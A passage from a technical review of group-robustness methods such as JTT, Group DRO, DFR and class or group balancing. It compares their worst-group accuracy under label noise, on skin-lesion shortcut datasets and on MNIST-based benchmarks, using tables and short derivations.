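The second term comes from majority examples recorded with the wrong attribute. If a minority group makes up 2% of the data and the noise is 10%, its apparent share is 6.6%, and almost three quarters of those apparent members come from the majority. The group then receives a smaller weight, and most of that weight goes to majority examples. The next table uses the paper's formula to show a minority group's true share after balancing, which should be 25%.

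| True share before balancing | No noise | 5% noise | 10% noise | 20% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 21% | 18% | 14% |
| 2% | 25% | 11% | 7% | 4% |
| 0.5% | 25% | 4% | 2% | 1% |

The same noise rate therefore lowers worst-group accuracy much more when the minority is rare. But Stromberg and colleagues prove that worst-group accuracy in this model never falls below ERM's. It declines smoothly as noise increases and reaches ERM's level when half of the attributes are wrong, because the weights then no longer favour the minority.

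In experiments on CelebA, worst-group accuracy with group weights fell from 85.2% without noise to 78.6% at 20% noise, still far above the 45% for retraining without weights. On MultiNLI, it fell from 74.2% to 66.0% at 10% noise, close to the 65.5% without weights. Noise had almost no effect on Waterbirds because the images used for retraining were already evenly split between backgrounds.

Stromberg and colleagues also proposed regularized annotation of domains (RAD), which needs no group labels for training. Like JTT, it upweights the examples that a simple first model misclassifies. RAD's first model is linear, with a strong penalty on its parameters. Its worst-group accuracy was 83.7% on CelebA and 68.1% on MultiNLI. It beat weighting by known groups when noise in the group labels was at least 5% on CelebA and at least 10% on MultiNLI. All these tests used correct class labels.

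### Wrong class labels

Oh and colleagues flipped class labels in the training data at random and compared JTT with ERM, Learning from Failure and their own method, END. The table gives worst-group accuracy at each noise rate.

| Dataset | Method | No added noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ERM | 68.7% | 64.8% | 64.9% | 62.9% |
| Waterbirds | JTT | 84.6% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
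| Waterbirds | Learning from Failure | 71.0% | 71.0% | 72.6% | 66.0% |
| Waterbirds | END | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 81.8% |
| CelebA | ERM | 48.7% | 47.7% | 48.0% | 48.5% |
| CelebA | JTT | 82.2% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 15.1% |
| CelebA | Learning from Failure | 78.8% | 8.0% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| CelebA | END | 82.6% | 79.7% | 81.1% | 77.8% |

JTT already performed worse than ERM at 10% noise on Waterbirds and at 20% on CelebA. At 30% noise, its average accuracy on Waterbirds was 10.7%. Its results on CelebA at 20% noise had a standard deviation of 36 points, which suggests that only some runs collapsed. Learning from Failure collapsed on CelebA at only 10% noise but held up on Waterbirds, so methods that upweight hard examples do not all fail at the same noise rate.

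These figures describe JTT with a large upweight factor. A search that included $\lambda = 1$, which is ordinary ERM, and used correctly labelled validation images should have avoided the worst results. Jo and colleagues found a similar effect with AFR, which retrains the last layer with more weight on high-loss examples. On noisy CivilComments data, the validation search led to nearly uniform weights, and worst-group accuracy fell only from 66.2% to 63.3% at 30% noise.

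END selects the examples its first model is uncertain about, instead of those it gets wrong. That model uses a loss that limits the influence of wrong labels, a penalty on overconfidence and an average over several versions of the network. If the model confidently disagrees with a wrong label, END can leave that example out. At 30% noise on Waterbirds, minority images made up at most 30% of the selected set, compared with 46% of JTT's error set on the original data, yet END still reached 81.8%.

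Oh and colleagues also tested naturally noisy data. The Davis dataset contains laboratory measurements of how strongly drugs bind to proteins. JTT does not apply here because the task is to predict a number instead of a class, so they built a similar method that repeats the training examples with the highest loss. Its worst-group squared error was 1.20, compared with 0.86 for ERM and 0.79 for END. The variation between runs was large, but the result suggests that upweighting hard examples can also do harm when the noise is natural.

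### Why a wrong label does more harm than a wrong selection

The gradient of the logistic loss shows how differently the two kinds of mistake affect training. Suppose a network correctly recognises a landbird on land with margin $z$. If the recorded label is right, the gradient has size $1/(1+e^{z})$. A wrong label reverses the sign of the margin, so the size becomes $1/(1+e^{-z})$. The ratio between them is

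$$\frac{1+e^{z}}{1+e^{-z}} = e^{z}$$

At $z=5$, the gradient from the mislabelled image is about 148 times as large as the gradient from the correctly labelled one, and it pushes the network towards the wrong label. Mistakenly upweighting a correctly labelled majority image therefore has little effect once the network has learned it, apart from changing the balance between groups. The effect of a mislabelled image grows as the network becomes more confident in the correct label, unless the network memorises the wrong one.

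Two further results from Jo and colleagues fit this explanation. Their method gives more weight to training images that resemble reference images from the minority groups, rather than using the loss to choose weights. When they flipped 30% of the reference labels, about 60% of the reference images labelled as waterbirds were actually landbirds. The training labels were unchanged, so the method upweighted less suitable images but did not teach the model the wrong class. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 90.9% to 82.5%, a much smaller drop than JTT's.

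On the coloured-digit dataset, where 25% of the labels are wrong by design, Jo and colleagues list worst-group accuracy of 67.3% for JTT and 3.4% for ERM. Even a classifier that read every digit correctly would score only about 75%, because the test labels have the same noise. JTT probably does well here because the colours match the recorded labels, including the wrong ones, in 80% of cases. Wrong labels are therefore no more common among digits that contradict the colour shortcut than among the others, so a first model that relies on colour does not concentrate them in the error set. On Waterbirds, by contrast, Oh and colleagues flipped labels after the backgrounds were in place, so most mislabelled images contradicted the background shortcut.

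### Label noise when the groups are known

Jo and colleagues quoted JTT's results under label noise from Oh and colleagues rather than rerunning it. They ran Group DRO, AFR and KNN-RAD themselves. KNN-RAD corrects labels by comparing similar images before it applies RAD. The table again shows worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Method | No added noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% |
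| Waterbirds | AFR | 88.3% | 58.7% | 61.2% | 52.9% |
| Waterbirds | KNN-RAD | 91.0% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
| Waterbirds | Jo and colleagues | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 89.3% | 66.9% | 59.5% | 54.8% |
| CelebA | AFR | 80.9% | 69.4% | 67.7% | 58.8% |
| CelebA | KNN-RAD | 83.9% | 80.0% | 78.1% | 70.2% |
| CelebA | Jo and colleagues | 90.4% | 87.6% | 82.8% | 78.2% |

Group DRO performed worse under label noise even though it had group labels for the training images. If it forms groups from the recorded class labels, 10% noise would move about 350 landbirds on land into the group "waterbirds on land", which would keep only about 50 correctly labelled images. On Waterbirds, Group DRO fell below the ERM results of Oh and colleagues at 20% noise, and AFR fell below them at 10%. On CelebA, both methods stayed above ERM. This comparison is rough because the two papers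 used different training setups.

Jo and colleagues then flipped labels only in the minority groups. On Waterbirds, flipping 60% of these labels affects about 144 images, or 3% of the training set, yet KNN-RAD's worst-group accuracy fell to 7.5%, down from 68.9% when 30% of all labels were wrong. Once most labels in a small group are wrong, KNN-RAD can no longer use similar images to correct them. On CelebA, where about 555 blond men would still have the right label, it reached 63.7%. Jo and colleagues' own method reached 78.3% on Waterbirds and 84.8% on CelebA. They did not test JTT in this setting.

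### Noise and group size together

None of these experiments varies the noise rate and the size of the minority independently. Oh and colleagues changed the noise but kept the groups in each dataset at their usual sizes. Jo and colleagues varied the minority's share on the coloured digits, but only for their own method and after removing all label noise. The method's worst-group accuracy fell from 98.4% with a minority share of 20% to 95.1% with a share of 1%. Even the 1% share contained about 300 images.

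Oh and colleagues came closest to combining label noise with a tiny minority, using an artificial dataset of points in a plane with 1,000 majority examples and five minority examples. They gave random labels to 20% of the data. JTT repeated each misclassified example 30 times and learned a boundary that fit the minority but not the majority. With two classes, about half of the random labels would be wrong, so there would be roughly 100 wrong labels and five minority examples. The test used only one noise rate and one minority size, so it cannot show how much each contributed to the failure.

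JTT's results on Waterbirds and CelebA cannot settle the question either. JTT failed at a lower noise rate on Waterbirds, whose smallest group has far fewer images than CelebA's. But the two smallest groups make up similar shares of their training sets, and Liu and colleagues also used a larger upweight factor and a much longer first training run for Waterbirds.

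## Skin-lesion images: reweighting on the ISIC collection

Medical images also contain shortcuts, though nobody added them deliberately. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) maintains a public archive of skin-lesion images, which researchers use to train networks to tell malignant lesions from benign ones. JTT did worse than ERM in two separate tests on these images. One of the two papers attributes this to the rarity of minority examples, but neither test isolates that cause.

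### Coloured patches and a missing group

Some ISIC images show a coloured patch stuck to the patient's skin near the lesion. Le and colleagues retrieved 20,394 images from the archive, with the following mix.

| | With patch | Without patch |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 8,349 | 9,532 |
| Malignant | 0 | 2,513 |

A network can learn from these images that a patch means a benign lesion. This would be dangerous for a patient who has both a patch and a cancer, but the collection has no such patient, so one of the four groups is empty. If every benign image has weight $w_b$ and every malignant image has weight $w_m$, the malignant share of the weight among images with patches is

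$$\frac{0 \cdot w_m}{0 \cdot w_m + 8{,}349\, w_b} = 0$$

No choice of positive weights changes this, and giving malignant images more weight makes the patch a better predictor. Before weighting, 21% of the images without patches are malignant. A weight of 3.8 on each malignant image raises their weighted share to 50%, while the share among images with patches stays at zero.

Reweighting can still reduce the weight of the benign images with patches, which create the shortcut. As that weight approaches zero, the correlation between patches and benign labels disappears from the training loss. But the network then learns almost nothing about patches, including how to ignore them.

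### Artificial images for the missing group

To measure the harm, Le and colleagues created the missing group by digitally adding patches outside the lesions in malignant images. Their test set has 821 malignant images with patches and 821 without. ERM did worst on malignant lesions with patches, classifying 34.4% of them correctly.

| Method | Artificial images used in training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
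|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 86.9% | 34.4% |
| DCWP | No | 86.4% | 45.1% |
| DFR, balanced by class only | No | 74.1% | 48.8% |
| PruSC | No | 86.1% | 75.1% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 87.7% | 59.0% |
| DFR, balanced by group | Yes | 87.4% | 77.7% |

Group-balanced DFR retrained the last layer on 60 images from each group, so 60 artificial images were enough to more than double worst-group accuracy. The smallest group in Waterbirds is about that size. Balancing therefore required some examples from each group, but not many. The test may overstate DFR's benefit, because the same procedure produced the patches for retraining and testing.

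Le and colleagues did not run JTT, but the closest method they compared, DCWP, also gives more weight to the mistakes of an ERM model and uses them to decide which of the network's connections to remove. The final ERM model had fitted about 99% of the training data, so DCWP had to use mistakes from earlier checkpoints. It gained 10.7 points over ERM without using any malignant images with patches, but still scored far below group-balanced DFR. Because DCWP also removes about half of the network's parameters, its gain cannot be credited to reweighting alone.

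PruSC, Le and colleagues' method, performed nearly as well as group-balanced DFR without using any examples of the missing group. It clusters the training images by their features in the trained network, then removes network connections so that images of the same class move closer together even if they come from different clusters. Benign lesions occur both with and without patches, so the benign images alone contain evidence that the patch does not define the class. Reweighting does not use that evidence directly, because it changes only how much each image counts.

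### When the worst group is the largest

Without artificial images, the test set has the same three groups as the training set, and the worst group can be a large one. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on the patch data with ERM. It correctly classified 96.5% of benign lesions with patches, 79.6% of malignant lesions and 55.9% of benign lesions without patches. The network apparently learned to associate the absence of a patch with cancer.

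Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy only from 55.9% to 58.5%, and average accuracy fell from 77.3% to 66.6%. The best method reached 67.5% worst-group accuracy and 79.6% average accuracy. It used a mask marking the patch in each image and trained the network to give the same answer when the pixels under the mask changed.

Heo and colleagues observe that group-based methods assume enough examples from every group, which medical imaging may not provide. But scarcity does not explain this result, because the group that ERM handled worst, benign lesions without patches, is the largest in the collection, and Group DRO had thousands of examples of it. The groups also differ in scale. Benign lesions with patches consistently appear smaller, which Heo and colleagues suggest may make them easier to classify even for a network that ignores the patch.

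### JTT on the patch data

Garg and colleagues ran JTT on another version of the patch data. Their training set has 9,861 benign lesions without patches, 7,420 benign lesions with patches and 1,843 malignant lesions. They trained the identification model for one epoch and used an upweight factor of 50.

They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the model gives a random malignant lesion a higher score than a random benign one. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows AUROC for all test images, for images without patches, and for lesions with a diagnosis confirmed by histopathology, the laboratory examination of tissue.

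| Method | All images | Without patches | Confirmed by histopathology |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.957 | 0.922 | 0.875 |
| Group DRO | 0.933 | 0.923 | 0.875 |
| DFR | 0.957 | 0.922 | 0.876 |
| EIIL | 0.958 | 0.921 | 0.877 |
| JTT | 0.892 | 0.862 | 0.827 |

JTT was the worst of these methods on all three measures, scoring 0.041 to 0.059 below the next-worst. Its standard deviation was at most 0.008, so variation between runs does not explain the gap.

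The comparison is weakened because Garg and colleagues took the ERM and Group DRO figures from *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) instead of training those models themselves. They were also presenting a competing method, their tree of easy and hard examples, which scored 0.959 on all images. But they did run DFR, which starts from a trained ERM model, and its results match the earlier ERM figures to within 0.001. A difference in training setup is therefore unlikely to explain JTT's lower score.

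The results also show that there was little to gain over ERM. No malignant lesion has a patch in either the training or the test set, so a model that uses the patch correctly ranks benign lesions with patches below malignant ones, which raises its AUROC on all images. The patch can't help on images without patches, and there even the best method, the tree, scored an AUROC of only 0.924, compared with 0.922 for ERM.

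The AUROC for all images is an average over benign lesions, so it splits exactly into two parts:

$$A_{\text{all}} = q\,A_{\text{patch}} + (1-q)\,A_{\text{no patch}}$$

Here $q$ is the share of benign test images with patches, and $A_{\text{patch}}$ is the AUROC for telling these patched benign images from malignant ones. If $q$ is 43%, as in the training data, $A_{\text{patch}}$ is about 1.00 for ERM, 0.95 for Group DRO and 0.93 for JTT. Group DRO seems to have relied less on the patch than ERM did, while ranking the lesions without patches as well as ERM. JTT was worse than ERM at telling benign images from malignant ones, both with and without patches on the benign images.

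### Possible reasons for JTT's loss

The lack of malignant lesions with patches is unlikely to be the cause, because the test set had none either. A model that called every lesion with a patch benign would have made no test errors on those lesions.

A more plausible explanation is that Garg and colleagues tuned JTT for one measure and reported another. They chose its settings by worst-group accuracy, which depends on the score threshold above which the model calls a lesion malignant. The reported measure, AUROC, depends only on the order of the scores, so moving the threshold doesn't change it.

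A simplified calculation shows how far the two measures can diverge. If the scores of malignant lesions and of benign lesions without patches follow normal distributions with the same spread, ERM's AUROC of 0.922 corresponds to means 2.0 standard deviations apart, and JTT's 0.862 to means 1.5 apart.

| Model | Threshold | Benign without patches | Malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Fewest errors in the training proportions | 97% | 57% |
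| JTT | Halfway between the means | 78% | 78% |
| ERM | Halfway between the means | 84% | 84% |

JTT could therefore have beaten ERM on worst-group accuracy, the metric used to choose its settings, and still have had a lower AUROC. Even then, the last row shows that moving ERM's threshold would have worked better than reweighting. The mismatch between the two metrics explains why the search might have selected a model that ranks lesions poorly, but not why JTT's ranking was poor.

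Wrong or doubtful labels could have made the ranking worse. If 1% of the images labelled benign showed malignant lesions and all of them entered the error set, those 173 images would have a total weight of about 8,600. If none of the 7,420 benign images with patches were in the error set, their total weight would be less than that. JTT also did worse on lesions with a confirmed diagnosis, so errors in the test labels alone cannot explain its result. Errors in the training labels could have contributed, but Garg and colleagues did not measure how common they are.

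The contents of the error set may matter most, but Garg and colleagues do not report them. The formula for the minority's share of the error set does not apply here because it assumes that the shortcut predicts a class for every image. The absence of a patch is weak evidence about the diagnosis, since 84% of the training images without patches are benign. After one epoch, a model might classify every lesion as benign, and the error set would then be the malignant class. Or the error set might also include many benign lesions that are hard to recognise.

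The tree placed 99.7% of benign lesions with patches in its easy branch and 47.3% of those without patches in its hard branch, which hints at which benign lesions JTT might misclassify. The next table compares the weights that would result if JTT's error set contained every malignant lesion and either no benign lesions or 47.3% of the benign lesions without patches.

| Share of total weight | ERM | Only malignant lesions in error set | Hard benign lesions also in error set |
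|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without patches | 52% | 9% | 71% |
| Benign with patches | 39% | 7% | 2% |
| Malignant | 10% | 84% | 27% |

In the first case, malignant lesions would make up 90% of the weight among images without patches, and the patch would become a much stronger shortcut. In the second, images with patches would carry little weight, and most of the weight would go to the largest group. JTT's estimated drop from 1.00 to 0.93 on benign lesions with patches fits the second case better, since a stronger patch shortcut should have kept that figure near 1.

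This is only indirect evidence that JTT upweighted a majority. The 47.3% describes where the tree placed images at test time, not which training images its first model got wrong. On ISIC, that first model also consisted of new output layers trained on top of a fixed pretrained network, whereas JTT normally trains the whole network. Counting the images from each group in JTT's error set would show whether it upweighted a majority.

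EIIL also uses an ERM model to infer groups. It looks for the split of the training data in which the relation between the model's predictions and the labels differs most, then applies Group DRO to the two parts. Its AUROC was about the same as ERM's on all three measures, so the damage in JTT may come from its particular error set, from repeating those images 50 times, or from both.

### Seven shortcuts in a small training set

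*Discover and Cure* (2023) claims that JTT fails on skin lesions because minority examples are rare. It tested JTT on ISIC images with seven possible shortcuts: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink marks and patches. It divided the images using "trap sets", a method from *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (2020). Trap sets strengthen the correlations between these artefacts and the diagnosis in the training data and reverse them in the test data, so a network that relies on the artefacts can do worse than random guessing.

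| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| ERM | 0.364 |
| JTT | 0.338 |
| Group DRO | 0.364 |
| Upweighting of known minority groups | 0.392 |
| DISC, with reweighting in place of image mixing | 0.359 |
| DISC, with randomly chosen images mixed in | 0.493 |
| DISC | 0.551 |

DISC, the paper's own method, estimates which visual features act as shortcuts for a class and mixes generated pictures of those features into training images of the other class. *Discover and Cure* presents JTT's result as support for its assumption that reweighting has limited effect when minority examples are rare.

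Minority examples were scarce. Seven artefacts that can each be present or absent give $2^7 = 128$ combinations, or 256 groups with the two diagnoses. The training set has 1,826 images, about seven per possible group, and the validation set has only 154. But the experiment did not vary the number of minority examples, so it cannot show that scarcity caused the failure. JTT scored only 0.026 below ERM, and ERM ranked lesions far worse than chance. Upweighting known groups did slightly better than ERM.

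The group labels were also incomplete, because methods that need them, such as Group DRO, received only the presence or absence of hair. In these data, rulers were much more strongly associated with the diagnosis than gel bubbles or ink were, and each hair-based group mixed images with and without rulers. Group DRO could therefore balance its groups and still leave most of the shortcuts in place.

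The version of DISC with reweighting seems to offer a cleaner comparison, because it uses the same estimates of the shortcuts as the full method. It gives training image $j$ the weight

$$w_j = \exp\left(-\sum_i P_i \max(0, \cos_{ij})\right)$$

where $P_i$ is the estimated importance of shortcut feature $i$ for the image's class, and $\cos_{ij}$ is the similarity between that feature and the image. The values of $P_i$ add up to 1 and a cosine is at most 1, so every weight lies between $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$ and 1. The largest possible ratio between two weights is about 2.7, compared with 50 for JTT on the patch data. The poor result therefore shows that mild reweighting was not enough, and leaves open what stronger weights would have done with the same information.

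### Group DRO with a group for every combination of artefacts

Reweighting did better on trap sets with more data and more detailed groups. In *Artifact-Based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models*, Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2022) trained models on 12,360 images from the 2019 ISIC collection to tell melanomas from benign lesions. They formed a group for each combination of the seven artefacts and the diagnosis, leaving out empty groups. Classifiers trained on a smaller annotated set supplied the artefact labels for most images, so some group labels were probably wrong.

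They could adjust the strength of the trap from 0 (a random split) to 1. At full strength, the correlation between dark corners and melanoma was 0.36 in training and −0.44 in testing, and for rulers it was 0.35 and −0.34. The next table shows AUROC at this setting.

| Training method | Original test images | Test images with the background hidden |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.58 | above 0.72 |
| Group DRO | 0.68 | 0.74 |

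Group DRO gained 0.10 even though many of its groups must have been small. The 256 possible groups average about 48 images each, and Bissoto and colleagues note that some may contain very few. They used a strong penalty on parameter size, early stopping, and Sagawa and colleagues' adjustment for small groups. This is the clearest success for reweighting on skin lesions, and it shows that small groups alone do not make the approach fail.

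Bissoto and colleagues chose the settings on validation images with the same bias as the training data, because they considered an unbiased validation set unrealistic. When they used information from the test data instead, Group DRO's AUROC reached 0.77. Poor tuning may therefore have lowered Group DRO's AUROC by almost as much as its gain over ERM.

For the second column of the table, Bissoto and colleagues replaced the skin around each test lesion with random noise and enlarged the lesion to fill the image, without retraining the networks. This improved ERM's results more than training with Group DRO had, so the ERM network must have learned useful features of the lesions despite the biased training data. With the background hidden, Group DRO improved on ERM by at most 0.02.

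The benefit depended on how biased the data were. With a weak trap, Group DRO did worse than ERM on the original images, because artefacts that predicted the diagnosis in training still helped in testing. On images from other collections, the full procedure improved results only where the artefacts resembled those in the training data. Bissoto and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned to ignore a known set of artefacts but not to prefer medically meaningful features.

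They also point out that current models do poorly for underrepresented populations, including Black, Hispanic and Asian people. Some skin-image datasets record skin type, age or the lesion's position on the body, which researchers could use to define groups. The groups in this experiment came only from artefacts and diagnoses, so Group DRO would not give more weight to a rare skin tone unless it coincided with one of those groups.

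## Benchmark comparisons: where reweighting gains and where it loses

Garg and colleagues compared methods on two datasets made from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The minority makes up 0.5% of the training images in both, but JTT did far better than ERM on one and slightly worse on the other.

### Coloured digits and missing 8s

In CMNIST, the task is to sort digits into five classes (0 or 1, 2 or 3, and so on). Each class has its own colour, which 99.5% of its training images share, and the rest have one of the other four colours. Of the 25 combinations of class and colour, 20 are minority groups, with about 13 images each. UMNIST, the two-class digit dataset mentioned earlier, keeps only 5% of the 8s in its training set.

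The table shows worst-group accuracy. The briefly trained model is the first stage of Garg and colleagues' tree, trained for two epochs on CMNIST and three on UMNIST.

| | CMNIST | UMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Minority images | 270, in 20 groups | 234, in one group |
| Share of training set | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Briefly trained model | 0.0% | 80.8% |
| ERM | 0.0% | 93.9% |
| JTT | 74.5% | 92.2% |
| Group DRO | 78.5% | 96.8% |

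On CMNIST, ERM relied almost entirely on colour. The test images have random colours, so a classifier that used only colour would get 20% right, and ERM averaged 20.1%. Such a model misclassifies nearly every minority image, so JTT gives these images more weight.

The 8s in UMNIST have no feature that indicates the wrong class as consistently as a colour does, and the briefly trained model already recognised most of them. If the 8s were the model's worst group and its error rates were the same on training images, it would have misclassified about 45 of the 8s and 700 other digits. Garg and colleagues chose an upweight factor of 20 for JTT, which would then raise the 8s from 0.5% of the total weight to only about 2%. This estimate is rough because JTT's own identification model trained for one epoch instead of three.

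The 234 images were enough for Group DRO, which was trained with group labels, to beat ERM by 2.9 points. JTT did only slightly worse than ERM, misclassifying about 17 more of the roughly 1,000 8s in the test set, and the ERM figure comes from *No Subclass Left Behind*, not from a run in the same setup.

JTT therefore seems to help when ERM follows a shortcut so closely that its errors identify the minority examples, and to help little when ERM already handles the minority well. This is an interpretation, since the two datasets also differ in their number of classes and in what makes the minority difficult. Upweighting hard examples can also fail when the shortcut is strong. *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022), the source of the CMNIST accuracies, reports that Learning from Failure, which also upweights such examples, scored 0.0% in the worst group.

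JTT also had unusually good validation data on CMNIST. *Correct-N-Contrast* set aside 12,000 randomly coloured images for validation, or about 480 per group, while its training set had only about 12 per minority group. JTT's settings could therefore be chosen using far more minority images than the network trained on.

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), ERM's worst-group accuracy on coloured digits fell as the colour shortcut strengthened, from 94.5% when colour and class were unrelated to 0.0% when their correlation reached 99.5%. DFR still recovered strong worst-group accuracy by retraining the last layer, so the network had learned useful features of the digits even though its predictions did not use them.

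### How majority images dilute the error set

*Correct-N-Contrast* also tested JTT on CMNIST with a less accurate first stage. It used each image's true colour in place of a first model's prediction, so the error set contained exactly the minority images. It then replaced a growing fraction of these predictions at random. The counts below are estimates that assume each replacement was equally likely to be any of the five classes.

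| Predictions replaced | Minority images in error set | Majority images in error set | Minority share | JTT's worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 240 | 0 | 100% | 78.4% |
| 1% | about 240 | about 380 | 39% | 70.2% |
| 10% | about 235 | about 3,800 | 6% | 53.8% |
| 25% | about 230 | about 9,600 | 2% | 43.6% |

Even in the last row, the error set contains about 95% of the minority, so recall barely changed. Precision fell sharply, however, and JTT lost 35 points. With a minority of 0.5%, upweighting majority images by mistake does considerable harm because it dilutes the minority's weight, although Kumar had argued from Waterbirds that such mistakes do little harm. At an upweight factor of 100, the minority's share of the total weight would fall from about 33% to 2%. But these majority images have correct labels, and JTT stayed far above ERM.

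With a real first model, JTT reached 74.5%, between the results for no noise and 1% noise. This suggests its error set was fairly clean, although results varied by several points between runs.

### Simple balancing as a rival to JTT

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared JTT with much simpler methods in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. They balanced either the classes or the known groups, by drawing examples from the smaller ones more often (reweighting) or by discarding examples from the larger ones (subsampling). For each method and dataset, they tried 50 random combinations of settings and chose among them by worst-group validation accuracy. The table shows worst-group test accuracy.

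| Method | Group labels for training images | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| JTT | No | 75.6% | 85.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% |
| Class reweighting | No | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| Class subsampling | No | 79.9% | 82.4% | 64.9% | 51.2% |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
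| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

JTT clearly beat ERM only on CivilComments, where class imbalance causes most of the difficulty and class reweighting did about as well as JTT. On CelebA, JTT was 4 points below ERM, but its results had a standard deviation of 7.7 points.

The search may have put JTT at a disadvantage. Idrissi and colleagues tried upweight factors from 4 to 100, so JTT could not fall back on ERM by using a factor of 1, an option that the guarantee by Liu and colleagues requires. Both methods also got 50 combinations of settings, although JTT had six settings to tune and ERM had only four.

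Simple balancing generally works well, but group DRO beats it by a large margin on MultiNLI. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that negation words are too rare in that dataset to be a dominant shortcut, so full balancing hurts the network more by limiting what it can learn from the data than it helps by removing the shortcut.

Group labels mattered more for choosing settings than for training. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, worst-group accuracy across the four datasets fell by 19.7 points for JTT and 15.6 for ERM. Restricting the choice to models with weak regularisation and no early stopping lowered worst-group accuracy by 9.9 points for JTT, but by only 1.5 for group subsampling.

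### Balancing classes over longer training

Idrissi and colleagues noticed that worst-group accuracy under reweighting peaked early in training and then declined. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) studied this decline in larger pretrained networks, using standard settings and no early stopping. On CelebA, they trained the networks for 20 epochs, about three times as many steps as usual.

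Classes can be balanced by upsampling (drawing examples from the smaller class more often), by upweighting (multiplying the loss on those examples) or by discarding data from the larger class. On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy under upsampling and upweighting collapsed during training until it was no better than without balancing.

LaBonte and colleagues believe the networks overfit the minority group within the smaller class. If each epoch on CelebA draws as many images as the training set contains, upsampling shows each image of a blond person about 67 times in 20 epochs and each image of a non-blond person about 12 times. The network can memorise the 1,387 images of blond men while learning little that applies to others. Well-tuned early stopping seemed to prevent the collapse.

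The experiment did not include JTT, but the finding is relevant to both of JTT's stages. JTT's upweighting factor of 50 on CelebA is almost nine times the 5.7 that balances the classes, so the second stage also depends on stopping at the right time. LaBonte and colleagues note that the first stage rests on the assumption that ERM's worst-group accuracy rises during training, which may hold only with suitable class balancing.

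The same collapse occurs when the groups are known. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, balanced the true groups, and upsampling and upweighting again failed on CelebA and CivilComments. Upweighting also failed on MultiNLI. A faulty error set cannot explain these results, because the method did not use the model's errors to select examples.

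Much of the damage from upweighting on CelebA was reversible. Hill and colleagues took a very poor network trained with upweighting and retrained its last layer on held-out images with balanced classes. Worst-group accuracy rose to within one standard deviation of the best ERM result, so the network must have kept useful features.

### When discarding majority data helps

Whether discarding data helps depends on where the small groups are. The next table applies class balancing by discarding to the training counts.

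| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 56 (1.2%) | 56 (2.5%) |
| Landbirds on water | 184 (3.8%) | about 56 (2.5%) |
| Blond men | 1,387 (0.9%) | 1,387 (2.9%) |

On CelebA, all the discarded images show non-blond people, who include large numbers of both men and women. The share of blond men in the data therefore triples, and LaBonte and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy improved. On Waterbirds, the larger class contains a small group, landbirds on water. Discarding removes more than two thirds of that group, and worst-group accuracy fell.

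Their rule is to be careful when the larger class contains a small minority group. This does not explain why class subsampling was 10 points below ERM on CivilComments in the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, because both groups in the larger, non-toxic class have more than 90,000 examples. Idrissi and colleagues suggested that random discarding might miss the worst group entirely, but balancing the classes in CivilComments keeps every toxic comment.

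LaBonte and colleagues also propose a compromise, which they call mixture balancing. It discards data from the larger class until the classes reach a chosen ratio, then upsamples the smaller class until they are balanced. A ratio of 1:1 amounts to discarding alone, and the original ratio to upsampling alone. At 2:1 on Waterbirds, about 111 landbirds on water remain, compared with 56 at 1:1, and training uses each waterbird twice as often as each landbird.

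| Dataset | Original class ratio | Best balancing method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 3.3:1 | Mixture at 2:1 | 81.1% |
| CelebA | 5.7:1 | Discarding to 1:1 | 74.1% |
| CivilComments | 7.8:1 | Mixture at 3:1 | 77.6% |

On Waterbirds, mixture balancing was only 1.2 points better than upsampling alone. The Waterbirds and CelebA results were also below those Liu and colleagues reported for JTT, though the networks and training lengths differed. Mixture balancing is most useful for protecting against the collapse when there are no group labels to guide early stopping.

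The benefit also depends on the size of the network. In *Group Robustness Under the Microscope*, a Georgia Tech thesis that draws together work by LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, Zhang (2025) reports that mixture balancing on Waterbirds reached 69.2% with a network of 3.4 million parameters and 81.1% with one of 88 million. Without class balancing, larger networks could lose more than 10 points. So the theory of memorisation, in which larger networks rely more on the shortcut, does not carry over directly to pretrained networks with balanced classes.

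### A comparison that includes health data

In 2023, *Change is Hard* compared 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and health data, training more than 10,000 models. The algorithms improved accuracy for rare subgroups under some types of shift but not others, so success on a benchmark with one strong shortcut is weak evidence that an algorithm will work on a medical dataset with a different problem.

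It also found a trade-off between worst-group accuracy and other important measures. JTT's low AUROC on skin lesions, after tuning for worst-group accuracy, fits this pattern.

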